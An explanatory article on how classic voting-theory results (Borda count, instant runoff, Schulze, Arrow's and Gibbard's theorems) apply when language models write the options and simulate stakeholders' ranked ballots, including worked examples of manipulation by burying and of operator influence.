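# Borda count and ranked voting by simulated stakeholders: which results of voting theory still hold

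## How simulated stakeholders vote on machine-written options

Voting theory, or social choice theory, is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one group decision. Its classical setting is an election with a short, fixed list of candidates, voters who have opinions about them, and a rule that picks a winner from their votes. Since about 2023, researchers have built AI systems that keep the rule but use language models to write the candidates and fill in the votes. The candidates may be plans, policy statements or draft messages, and there is one vote for each person or group with a stake in the outcome.

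*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using language models to write options and predict votes on them. First, an ordinary ballot cannot offer a choice that nobody thought of. The Brexit referendum offered only staying or leaving, so a compromise could not win, however popular it was. Second, if a process produces new options as it goes along, nobody has voted on them yet, so their votes have to be predicted. Language models can do both jobs, at least roughly. An older line of work called virtual democracy used conventional machine learning to learn stakeholders' views on self-driving cars, food donations or kidney exchange, and then counted their predicted votes, but always over a fixed set of options.

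The options, which voting theorists call candidates or alternatives, are the machine-written texts being voted on. A simulated stakeholder is a model that produces a ranking on behalf of a described person or group. Each ranking is a ballot, and all the ballots in one vote make up a profile. The operator is the party that writes the stakeholder descriptions, sets any weights, chooses the counting rule and runs the vote.

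### From a description to a ballot

The procedure starts with a model writing k options. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for people deciding what to say, such as a chief executive launching a phone. The model first lists pieces of advice, some deliberately unorthodox, and then drafts three messages for each of several combinations of that advice.

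In Liu and colleagues' system, the model also generates the stakeholders. For the phone launch, it might name media outlets as an audience, write a short profile of them, and set the question they will judge by, such as which presentation would get the phone more coverage. It also gives each audience a weight. The user only describes the situation and caps the number of audiences, so the model largely determines who votes and how much each vote counts. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) left less to the model in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*. They simulated a referendum on transit funding in Chicago, with one simulated stakeholder for each of the city's 77 community areas. They wrote the 27 policy options themselves by combining three levels each of fare, sales tax and driver fee.

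The way to turn a description into a ballot that takes the least compute is to put the whole list of options in a single prompt. Yan and colleagues showed each simulated community all 27 policies with their costs and travel times. They told it to consider disposable income, non-essential spending and access to destinations, then return a written rationale and a ranked top five.

Pairwise prompting takes far more computation. Liu and colleagues chose it because their drafts were often close in quality, and when a model rates drafts one at a time, its ratings tend to be too coarse to separate them. They showed each simulated audience two drafts at a time and asked which was better, giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With k options there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 32 options require 496 comparisons per stakeholder. Model judges also have a position bias, meaning that their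 verdict may change if the two texts swap places in the prompt. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), which applies pairwise judging to machine translations, offsets this bias by running every pair in both orders. For 32 options, that would double the number of comparisons to 992 per stakeholder.

A system can also predict scores and sort them into a ranking. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), drafts statements of common ground for a group of real people. A second model uses what each person has written to predict how strongly that person would agree with each draft. The system then converts the predictions into one ranking per person, which discards the sizes of the scores. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues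 (2026) defend this choice on the grounds that adding up scores would assume a common scale for different people's strength of feeling and might reward participants who exaggerate.

Once a rule has picked a winner, the process can stop, as it does in the Chicago referendum, or the options can go back for revision. In the Habermas Machine study, participants wrote critiques of the winning statement, the model used them to draft new statements, and another vote followed. *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a system that selects plans by weighted Borda count, a points rule, and repeats the cycle of voting and revision several times without any people.

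### The counting rules

In a Borda count with k options, each ballot gives k − 1 points to its first choice, k − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last, and the option with the highest total wins. If stakeholders carry weights, the rule multiplies each ballot's points by its weight, so a stakeholder of weight two counts like two stakeholders who agree. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) scores personal-finance models with the Borda count and gives a practical reason for using it with model judges: every place in the ranking carries information, and counting only first places discards small but consistent advantages.

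An option's Borda score is also the number of head-to-head wins it collects over all ballots and rivals, because the first option on a ballot ranks above k − 1 others, the second above k − 2, and so on. Liu and colleagues' pairwise points therefore add up to a Borda score, provided each audience's answers form a consistent ranking.

Instant-runoff voting counts only first places in each round. It removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers its ballots to their next remaining choices, and repeats until one option is left. Yan and colleagues stop as soon as an option holds a majority of the remaining ballots, which produces the same winner sooner.

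A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet thought such an option should win. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda thought the size of each victory and defeat should count too. The dispute is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots. Four ballots rank the options ABC (A first, B second, C third), four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

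The Schulze method resolves such cases by comparing chains of majority victories, and it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines the strength of a chain as the strength of its weakest link. On the 23 ballots, A has a direct victory over B of strength 12. But B has a chain to A through C, with links of 13 and 15, so the chain has strength 13 and B ranks ahead of A. B also has a direct victory over C of strength 13, while C's only chain to B runs through A and has strength 12. B therefore wins. On the same ballots, the Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A over B by 12 to 11.

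Voting rules can disagree even when the rankings contain no majority cycle. Suppose five simulated stakeholders rank three plans, A, B and C. Three rank them ABC and two rank them BCA. A beats each of the other plans by three votes to two in pairwise comparisons, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to A's 6 when first, second and third places earn 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Option | Points from three ABC ballots | Points from two BCA ballots | Borda total | First places |
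|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

B wins the Borda count by one point, although A is ranked first on three of the five ballots. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner and therefore the Schulze winner. A also wins the instant runoff, in which C is eliminated first, with no first-place votes, and then B, with two.

B's extra point comes from its head-to-head wins. A is ranked above B on three ballots and above C on three, for six points. B is ranked above A on only two ballots but above C on all five, for seven. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring a compromise over an option with a narrower majority behind it. B fits that description, since no ballot ranks it last and two rank A last. Whether this is a fault depends on what the vote is for. A group looking for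 a joint statement may well want B, but an operator who has promised majority rule would break that promise by choosing it.

### Two meanings of "ranked-choice voting"

In American usage, ranked-choice voting means instant-runoff voting, the rule that Maine and Alaska use in statewide elections. The Borda count and the Schulze method also use ranked choices, so the name is misleading, as Procaccia (2025) says in *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture slides.

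Papers on AI have added to the confusion by using "ranked-choice" in three different senses. Tanugula and colleagues put the heading "Stakeholder Ranked-Choice Voting" over the formula for a weighted Borda count. Yan and colleagues use "Ranked-Choice voting" for instant runoff. Tessler and colleagues call the Schulze method a way of implementing a ranked-choice scheme. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), which pools model-made rankings of language models, avoids the problem by listing the Borda count and instant runoff separately under their own names.

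The distinction matters because the two rules fail in different ways. Moving an option up on some ballots can make it lose an instant runoff, but never a Borda count. Adding reworded copies of a plan can change the winner of a Borda count from one plan to a different one, but, ties aside, it cannot do that in an instant runoff. A reader who takes "ranked-choice voting" in its American sense, to mean instant runoff, and looks up its known defects may worry about a defect the system does not have and miss one it does. In the five-ballot example, the same reader would expect A to win, but B does.

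### Claims about rules and claims about voters

Voting theory was developed for human voters, who have interests of their own, and only some of its warnings apply to ballots simulated by a language model. Whether a given theorem applies depends on what it assumes about ballots and whether simulated ballots meet those assumptions. Fish and colleagues take a similar approach. They prove what their process guarantees if the model answers every query perfectly, and then test how close a real model comes.

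Many of the best-known theorems are about how ballots are counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a voting method as a function that assigns a group decision to each possible profile of ballots, and a function gives the same output wherever its input came from. If three ballots rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, the Borda count elects B, whether five residents filled them in or one model did so under five descriptions. Such a result applies whatever the voters' psychology, and even if they have none, unless the profiles that cause the problem never come up.

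The warning that voters will bury a strong rival at the bottom of their ballots is a prediction about behaviour, and it holds only if voters care which option wins and choose their ballots accordingly. The encyclopedia entry separates sincere voters, whose ballots reflect their opinions, from strategic voters, who submit whatever ballot they expect to bring about the outcome they want. A prompt that asks a model to rank some plans as a shopkeeper would does not obviously call for strategic reasoning, though an operator could write one that does.

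A voting rule is manipulable if, in some profile, a voter can get a result it prefers by reporting something other than its true ranking. The rule determines whether such profiles exist, although this definition assumes that voters have true rankings that can differ from the ones they report. Whether voters will find and exploit these profiles is a separate question about their behaviour. The operator usually has aims even where the simulated stakeholders have none.

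The theorems assume that each ballot ranks every pair of options, and that a ballot putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Sorting options by score produces such a ranking unless scores tie. A whole-list prompt does too, as long as the model returns every option exactly once. The ballots in the Chicago referendum fall short because each leaves 22 of the 27 policies unranked, so the voting rule needs a convention for the gaps. Schulze treats unranked options as tied with one another below all the ranked ones, while an instant runoff has to set aside a ballot whose five choices have all been eliminated. Pairwise answers can fail more badly, because the format allows a model to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle is not a ranking, so the theorems don't apply to it.

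Even a perfectly formed ballot may not match the views of the people it stands for, and theorems about counting votes don't address this problem. In one round of the Chicago simulation, a policy with a 1% sales tax, a 75-cent fare and a 50-cent driver fee won under instant runoff and under two versions of approval voting, in which each community lists the policies it accepts. But the results did change with the language model playing the communities. When instant runoff was repeated for ten rounds, that policy won all ten with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5, it won four, and a policy with half the sales tax won the other six.

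## Arrow's impossibility theorem applied to machine-made ballots

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known theorem about counting ballots in 1950, while still a graduate student. It concerns rules that turn a profile into a group order, meaning one ranking of all the options, possibly with ties. The Borda count does this by sorting the options by their points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such a rule:

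- Every profile allowed: the rule gives a result for any combination of rankings.
- Transitivity: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every ballot ranks A above B, so does the group order.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each ballot orders A and B.
- No dictator: there is no single voter whose strict preferences always appear in the group order, whatever the other ballots contain.

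With at least three options and two voters, any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator, so no rule meets all five. With only two options, simple majority voting meets all five.

### Why a dictator appears

A common proof tracks which groups of voters can decide the outcome. Assume that no ballot contains ties. Suppose that in some profile everyone in a group G ranks A above B, everyone else ranks B above A, and the rule ranks A above B. By independence, it does so in every profile with the same split. Now let the members of G rank the options ABC, and let everyone else put B first and order A and C however they like. The rule still puts A above B. It puts B above C by unanimity, so by transitivity it puts A above C. The voters outside G ordered A and C freely, so by independence the rule ranks A above C whenever everyone in G does. Repeating the argument with other options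 shows that the same holds for every pair.

By unanimity, all the voters together have this power. The proof then splits this group into two parts. Let the first part rank the options ABC, the second BCA, and everyone outside the group CAB. The whole group ranks B above C, so the rule does too. If the rule also ranks A above C, the first part alone has power over every pair, because only it ranks A above C. If the rule does not, C is at least as high as A, so B must be above A. Only the second part ranks B above A, so the second part has the power. Either way, a smaller group has the power, and repeated splitting ends with one voter.

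The three rankings in that last step produce a majority cycle. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that a rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity must, for some profile, produce a cycle through every option, so no option comes first.

The proof uses only the order of the options on the ballots, not what voters want. It requires a finite number of voters, since otherwise the splitting might never reach a single voter. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) cites a result by Peter Fishburn that an infinite electorate need not have a dictator. An operator cannot use this exception because a panel of simulated stakeholders is always finite.

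### How the counting rules break independence

The Borda count meets every condition except independence. In the earlier example of three ABC and two BCA ballots, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If two of the ABC ballots become ACB, A keeps its 6 points, B drops to 5 and C rises to 4. A now beats B, even though three ballots still rank A above B and two still rank B above A.

Instant runoff also violates independence. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example in which 40% of ballots rank the options ABC, 35% CBA and 25% BAC. B has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its ballots pass to A, and A wins. If the CBA voters switch to BCA, B wins outright with 60% of first places, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

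Choosing a different ranking rule may make failures of independence rarer or easier to accept, but it can't eliminate them unless simulated ballots fall outside the theorem's assumptions.

### Whether simulated ballots meet the assumptions

Full-list prompts normally supply the complete, transitive rankings that the theorem needs, but pairwise prompts may not.

Unanimity is easy to satisfy when the system counts ballots explicitly. Under the Borda count, an option that every ballot ranks above another gets more points from every ballot. Unanimity is harder to satisfy when the system trains a reward model, a network that gives each text a single score, on everyone's pooled comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes research showing that such training can amount to an unacknowledged Borda count. But a reward model can produce only the orderings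 its mathematical form permits. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), an optimally trained linear reward model can score B above A even when everyone prefers A. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that polynomials of any fixed degree have the same defect, with as few as three voters, and so do small neural networks of any fixed width.

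Most of these systems need only a winner, not a full, transitive group order, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick only a winner. A cycle in the group's preferences can also let the batching determine the winner when the list is too long for one prompt and the operator votes on it in batches. Take three ballots, ABC, BCA and CAB, and decide each pair by majority. If the batches are A with B and B with C, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final. If they are A with C and B with C, the finalists are C and B, and B wins. The encyclopedia entry also considers letting ties be intransitive while keeping strict preferences transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that this only replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and in which each member holds a veto.

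The ban on dictators can be stricter than it sounds if the possible ballots are limited. The encyclopedia entry describes a committee of three that votes by majority and includes Zelig, a conformist who always adopts the ranking of whoever sits closest. Zelig is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense even though he has no influence of his own. A simulated stakeholder on such a committee would also count as a dictator if its ballot always matched another member's.

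That leaves the requirement that every profile be allowed. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it makes no sense for moral criteria, because a criterion ranks given alternatives in only one way. A simulated stakeholder is less fixed than a criterion, since the same model, description and list of options can produce different ballots. With Claude 3.5, for instance, the winner of the simulated Chicago referendum varied from round to round. Arrow's own reason for the requirement was that people choose a voting rule before they know the preferences it will have to handle. That reason also applies here, because an operator typically chooses the rule before the model has written any ballots.

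### Single-peaked ballots

Arrow's theorem no longer applies if the ballots are certain to stay within a suitably restricted family, of which the standard example is single-peaked rankings. Suppose three plans differ only in whether their budget is low, medium or high. A ballot is single-peaked if, on either side of its top choice, it ranks plans lower the further their budgets are from that choice. No ballot may therefore put the medium budget last, though one that puts it first may put either extreme last.

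Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of ballots are all single-peaked along the same line, pairwise majority voting always produces a ranking. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which has as many other voters' favourites on one side as on the other. For example, if three ballots rank budgets as low, medium, high; high, medium, low; and medium, high, low, the medium budget beats each of the others by two to one. For an even number of voters, Hervé Moulin suggested adding a "phantom" voter, whose ballot is fixed.

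The family of allowed ballots has to exclude combinations that cause cycles, such as ABC, BCA, CAB. Restricting ballots to single-peaked ones does this. If an operator places the three options on a line, a single-peaked ballot never ranks the middle option last. Each option comes last on one of these three ballots, so one of them is excluded whichever option is in the middle.

Similar ballots can still produce a majority cycle. Suppose three simulated stakeholders rank ten plans. They all put A, B and C in the top three places and agree on the order of the other seven, but they order the top three ABC, BCA and CAB. Any two of these ballots agree on 43 of the 45 pairs, yet majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. So an operator cannot rule out cycles just because a model tends to give similar answers for every stakeholder.

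Arranging the options along a natural-sounding line does not guarantee single-peaked ballots either. The Chicago policies varied in fare, sales tax and driver fee, so there was no single line. Even with one line, a model might rank both extremes above the middle. An operator who needs the guarantee could ask each stakeholder only for its ideal budget and then rank the plans by their distance from it. Every ballot would then be single-peaked by construction, but the operator would have assumed a pattern that a free ranking might have contradicted.

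Restricting ballots to single-peaked rankings also lets majority voting meet Arrow's conditions, but the Borda count still violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The five-ballot example, with three ABC and two BCA ballots, is single-peaked along the line A, B, C. If the two BCA ballots become BAC, the profile is still single-peaked and every ballot still orders A and B as before. But A's Borda total rises from 6 to 8 while B's stays at 7, so the winner changes from B to A.

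Other families also work. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which treats the metrics in AI benchmarks as voters, draws on a condition that Amartya Sen published in 1966. In its usual form, for every three options, the voters must agree on one that is not the best, or one that is not the worst, or one that is not in the middle. Like Black's condition, this must hold for every profile that might arise, so checking past ballots is not enough to establish it.

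### Independence and menu effects

Arrow's independence condition is easily confused with the menu effect, in which a judge's own ranking of A and B changes because other options appear alongside them. For example, a model might rank A above B when it sees only those two, but B above A when the prompt also contains C. This change happens when the voter produces its ballot, whereas Arrow's condition concerns the rule that counts the ballots.

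A voting rule can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and still give a result that depends on which options the simulated stakeholders are shown. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence because it compares A and B using only how each ballot orders those two. Suppose three of five simulated stakeholders prefer A to B when shown only those options. The operator then adds C to the prompt, and one of the three now ranks B above A, so the majority now prefers B to A by three to two. This doesn't violate independence, which requires the same result only if every ballot orders A and B as it did before, and one ballot has changed.

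Conversely, the result can change even when no voter shows a menu effect. In the five-ballot example, B wins the Borda count, but if the operator strikes C from the ballots, A beats B by three to two.

An operator can separate the voting rule's effect from menu effects by dropping an option in two ways. Striking C from the existing ballots leaves each stakeholder's order of A and B unchanged, so any change in the group's order of them comes from the rule. Asking the model to rank the shorter list from scratch can also introduce menu effects and random variation between runs. Arrow seems to have blurred a related distinction. To motivate independence, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. As the encyclopedia entry notes, nobody's preferences need to change in that example, whereas his condition compares profiles in which preferences do change and the list of candidates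 stays fixed.

### What Arrow's theorem proves about AI alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Mishra treats the human raters as voters and the outputs as options, and concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI by democratic means. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. It leaves open whether one rule is best, or is the only one to meet some other reasonable set of conditions. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone aggregating rankings has to relax Arrow's independence condition and let preferences about other options affect how two options are ranked.

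Mishra also uses Sen's theorem on individual rights, which shows that no rule can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity and give each of at least two people the final say over some pair of options. In Mishra's example, two raters rank three statements about a political party, one as 3, 1, 2 and the other as 2, 3, 1. If the first has the final say between 1 and 2, and the second between 2 and 3, then 1 must beat 2 and 2 must beat 3. But both raters prefer 3 to 1, so unanimity requires 3 to beat 1, which makes a cycle. The Borda count doesn't give any stakeholder this kind of final say. Sen's theorem matters to a simulated vote only if the operator has promised stakeholders such a say, for example over a clause that affects them alone.

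Mishra recommends, among other things, that developers publish the voting rule they use. This advice is sound even without either theorem, because different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots.

### Scores instead of rankings

Arrow's framework allows only rankings, so one response is to collect more information, such as grades. If an odd number of stakeholders grade every option, a rule can rank the options by median grade. The group's order of A and B then depends only on the grades of A and B, and according to the encyclopedia entry, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once grades replace rankings. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) also attributes the impossibility to an often hidden assumption that the rule receives only rankings.

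Sen showed that numerical scores are not enough to escape Arrow's theorem unless they are also comparable between people. Suppose one stakeholder scores A at 9 and B at 6, and another scores A at 4 and B at 6. A wins on total points, 13 to 12. But we can't tell from the scores whether a point stands for the same strength of feeling in both stakeholders. If each of the second stakeholder's points stood for twice as much feeling as the first's, their two-point preference for B would outweigh the first's three-point preference for A.

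The same model produces every simulated stakeholder's scores on the same scale, but this doesn't show that a 7 written for a shopkeeper and a 7 written for a commuter stand for equally strong preferences. A description that makes someone sound enthusiastic could raise all of that person's scores. According to the encyclopedia entry, if people may differ widely in what earns a given grade, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. The theorem no longer applies if an operator decides to treat all 7s as equal, but that decision is a judgment about whose preferences are stronger, and the model's arithmetic does not justify it.

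Maskin points out that an experimenter can check whether someone who reports preferring A to B really does by offering both and seeing which one the person takes, but that there is no known way to check how strong the preference is. With a simulated stakeholder, even the choice test only compares one output of the model with another.

Scoring has the practical advantage of preventing menu effects if the model grades each option in a separate prompt, without seeing the others. However, separate ratings are coarse, which led Liu and colleagues to choose pairwise comparisons.

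### Leaving part of the decision to chance

The rule can also use a lottery. Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on rules that return probabilities, and suggest that these may suit language models, which already vary their answers. The simplest version draws one ballot at random and adopts it. With three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, A finishes above B with probability 60%, wherever the ballots rank C. If every ballot ranks one option above another, the result does too, and no voter is a dictator before the draw. The drawback is that a plan with 40% support wins 40% of the time.

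Arrow's theorem still applies even though a language model may return different ballots on different runs, because it covers whatever profile of ballots results. Randomness could avoid the theorem only if it were part of the voting rule.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves versions of the theorem for rules that use only a random sample of a population's opinions, as happens when developers train a model on preference data. Its conditions must hold with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. It adds a condition called convergence, which requires the rule to settle on one order of A and B unless the population is evenly split between them. With three or more outcomes per issue, no rule satisfies unanimity, independence and convergence in this sense. The random ballot fails convergence because, if 40% of the population prefers B to A, it puts B above A 40% of the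 time however large the sample. An operator who simulates a sample of a city's residents can therefore reduce sampling error by adding more of them, but this doesn't remove the conflict between the conditions.

That result assumes that the rule may return any combination of rankings across issues. A trained model may be unable to do this because its answers to related questions tend to be correlated. Qiu's second theorem covers this case. In it, A is privileged over B if every permitted result that ranks B above A is still permitted when the two are swapped. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the impossibility still holds whenever some issue has a cycle of such privileges among three or more outcomes. Limits on what a model can express therefore avoid the impossibility only if they break all of these cycles.

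### A weaker independence condition

Arrow defended independence of irrelevant alternatives partly by arguing that nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options. This argument has little force for simulated ballots, because a model will rank abandoned drafts as readily as drafts still under consideration. The extra rankings may also indicate how strong a preference is, which is a reason to use them.

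Maskin builds on this idea with a modified condition, which requires the group's order of A and B to stay the same only if each ballot keeps both its order of A and B and the number of options between them. When two ABC ballots become ACB, C moves between A and B, so the condition allows the group's order of A and B to change. The reason is that, for an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options, the gap in value between A and B is on average larger when a third option falls between them. If three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, for instance, the expected gap is 0.25 between neighbours and 0.5 between first and last.

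Plurality voting and instant runoff fail this weaker condition. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets it along with several mild requirements, such as equal treatment of voters and options. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows that with three options, some quite different rules also meet the weaker condition. According to *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024), with four or more options, the only rules that meet it and treat voters and options equally are the Borda count, its reverse and a rule that declares everything tied. A Borda count that gives stakeholders different weights still meets the weaker condition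 and violates only the equal treatment of voters.

Other ways of weakening independence do not single out the Borda count. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) uses the condition that a change in the head-to-head result between two other options, C and D, can never switch the winner from A to B. The Borda count satisfies this condition because an option's score depends only on its own head-to-head results, but several rules that elect the Condorcet winner satisfy it too.

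Maskin's reason for accepting the modified condition, unlike the theorem itself, depends on the voters and the options. It assumes that the number of plans a stakeholder ranks between A and B is evidence of how strongly the stakeholder prefers one to the other. A simulated ballot could provide this evidence if the model's rankings track the preferences of the people it represents and the plans are varied. But if the model has written five versions of one plan and all five are ranked between A and B, the distance between A and B mostly reflects the number of versions.

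## Misreporting under the Borda count when the voter is simulated

The Borda count depends on how many options each ballot places between A and B, so a voter who prefers A can help it beat B by moving other options between them. Suppose three stakeholders' true rankings of four plans are ABCD, BACD and BADC. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the first stakeholder reports ACDB instead, A wins by 7 to 6.

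| Option | Total if all three report truthfully | Total if the first reports ACDB |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

Voting theorists call this burying. The first stakeholder ranks A first either way, so A's total stays the same, and A wins because B loses two points. The false ballot works because C and D are too far behind for their extra points to make either of them win.

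Burying can backfire when both sides do it. Suppose two stakeholders' true rankings are ABCD and the other two's are BACD. If they all report truthfully, A and B tie with 10 points each. If they all rank the rival last, the ballots become two ACDB and two BCDA, and C wins with 8 points against 6 each for A and B, although C is every stakeholder's true third choice. If both of A's supporters bury B but only one of B's supporters buries A, A wins with 8 points to C's 7 and B's 6. When B's other supporter also buries A, the winner therefore changes from that supporter's second choice to its third.

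### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A different points scale would not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about every rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. As Gibbard (1977) states it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, at least one of the following must be true of such a rule:

- It is manipulable.
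- It has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- No more than two options can ever win.

With k options, where k is at least three, and two or more equally weighted stakeholders, the Borda count has no dictator and any option can win, so it must be manipulable. But if one stakeholder's weight is more than k − 1 times everyone else's combined, its first choice always wins, so it has no reason to misreport and the others have no influence. For example, with four plans and two other stakeholders of weight one, any weight above six makes the third stakeholder a dictator.

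Gibbard's proof, which Vlek (2009) outlines in the seminar slides *Allan Gibbard*, builds on Arrow's theorem. Gibbard starts with a rule that nobody can manipulate and under which at least three options can win. To compare A with B, he moves both to the top of every ballot without changing their order, lists the other options below them in one fixed order, and checks whether A or B wins. The result depends only on how each ballot orders A and B, so these comparisons satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rest of the proof shows that they also form a ranking and meet Arrow's other conditions, apart from the ban on dictators. By Arrow's theorem, the comparisons must have a dictator, and the same voter is also a dictator under the original rule.

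### Written opinions as votes

Participants in the Habermas Machine's simulated election submit written opinions instead of rankings, so the theorem about ranked ballots does not directly cover them. But Gibbard derived that theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) from a more general result that does cover them.

The general result covers game forms, meaning any procedure that turns the players' actions into an outcome without using chance. An action can be a ranked ballot, a bid or a paragraph of text. An action is dominant for a player if it serves that player's goals at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and every player has a dominant action whatever their preferences, then one player is a dictator, who can secure any of the outcomes by choosing the right action.

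Suppose several residents each write a paragraph about local transport, a model predicts how each of them would rank some draft statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. If the operator switches off the model's randomness, this process is a game form in which each resident's action is the paragraph they write. Unless one resident can secure any outcome alone, at least one resident could have preferences for which no paragraph is best regardless of what the others write. This holds for any voting rule, however accurate the model's predictions are.

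Vlek points out that a game form does not specify which action is honest. An honest ballot reports the voter's true ranking, but many paragraphs could honestly express the same view. The theorem applies whatever standard of honesty the operator adopts. If the honest paragraph were always a best choice, every resident would have a dominant action, and one resident would have to be a dictator.

The players in a game form are whoever chooses the actions. The simulated Chicago referendum had no real participants, only researchers who set up the communities and the vote. Without randomness, such a procedure is a game form with one player, the operator, who can obtain any outcome the procedure can produce. The operator is therefore a dictator in Gibbard's sense, and Gibbard's theorem holds trivially.

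### Procedures that use chance

Language models usually sample their outputs, so many of these systems mix voting with chance. Gibbard's 1977 paper covers rules that use ranked ballots to give each option a probability of winning. A voter manipulates such a rule by misreporting their ranking to get a lottery with higher expected utility.

Gibbard proved that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either ignores all ballots but one or can elect only one of two fixed options. Two examples are the random ballot and a majority vote between two options drawn at random.

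Gibbard also quotes a scheme by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which each voter gives more lottery tickets to higher choices. If the tickets match Borda points, the truthful ballots ABCD, BACD and BADC give A seven of the 18 tickets, B eight, C two and D one. If the first stakeholder buries B by voting ACDB, A still has seven tickets, but B loses one to C and one to D. This worsens the first stakeholder's prospects, because it prefers B to both C and D. However, even with truthful ballots, C or D wins one time in six, although every voter ranks both below A and B. Gibbard showed that, with three or more options, an unmanipulable rule can prevent an option from winning when every voter prefers another only if the rule amounts to drawing one voter by lot and electing that voter's first choice.

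Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, proved a similar result for procedures with any finite set of actions, if players use their dominant actions. Only finitely many texts fit within a given length limit, so the result also covers written opinions. Sampling from a language model therefore does not in itself prevent manipulation. A Borda count over sampled ballots still combines several people's input to choose among many options, so it is generally not one of Gibbard's mixtures.

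### Who could have a reason to misreport

The real person whose opinion the model reads may care a great deal about the result. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input, and that some participants may learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding exactly how it works. A resident who prefers plan A but could live with plan B might write that B is unacceptable, hoping the model will predict that they rank it last. Converting scores to rankings limits the effect of such exaggeration but doesn't prevent burying, because exaggeration can still change the order.

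Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions and letting them correct errors. This could make the ballots more accurate, but it would also let participants bury a rival directly, without guessing how the model will interpret a paragraph.

People can also influence ballots earlier, by supplying the comparisons that train a model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks texts as a Borda count would, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and a model that can learn any scores. The people making the comparisons therefore have an incentive to misreport, for example by marking a strong rival to their preferred text as worse whenever it appears. This result applies less directly to the Habermas Machine, which does not pool its participants' preferences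 into one score.

The operator can have more influence than any participant. In the three-ballot example, it could reword the first stakeholder's description until the model ranks B last. It could also repeat the vote with the same descriptions. In the Chicago simulation with Claude 3.5, one policy won four of the ten rounds. If each round gave that policy an independent 40% chance, an operator who wanted it to win would have a 78% chance of getting that result within three attempts, and could then publish only that run. No voting rule can prevent this, because a rule applies only to the ballots the operator submits. Committing in advance to the descriptions, the model version and the number of runs would make such interference harder.

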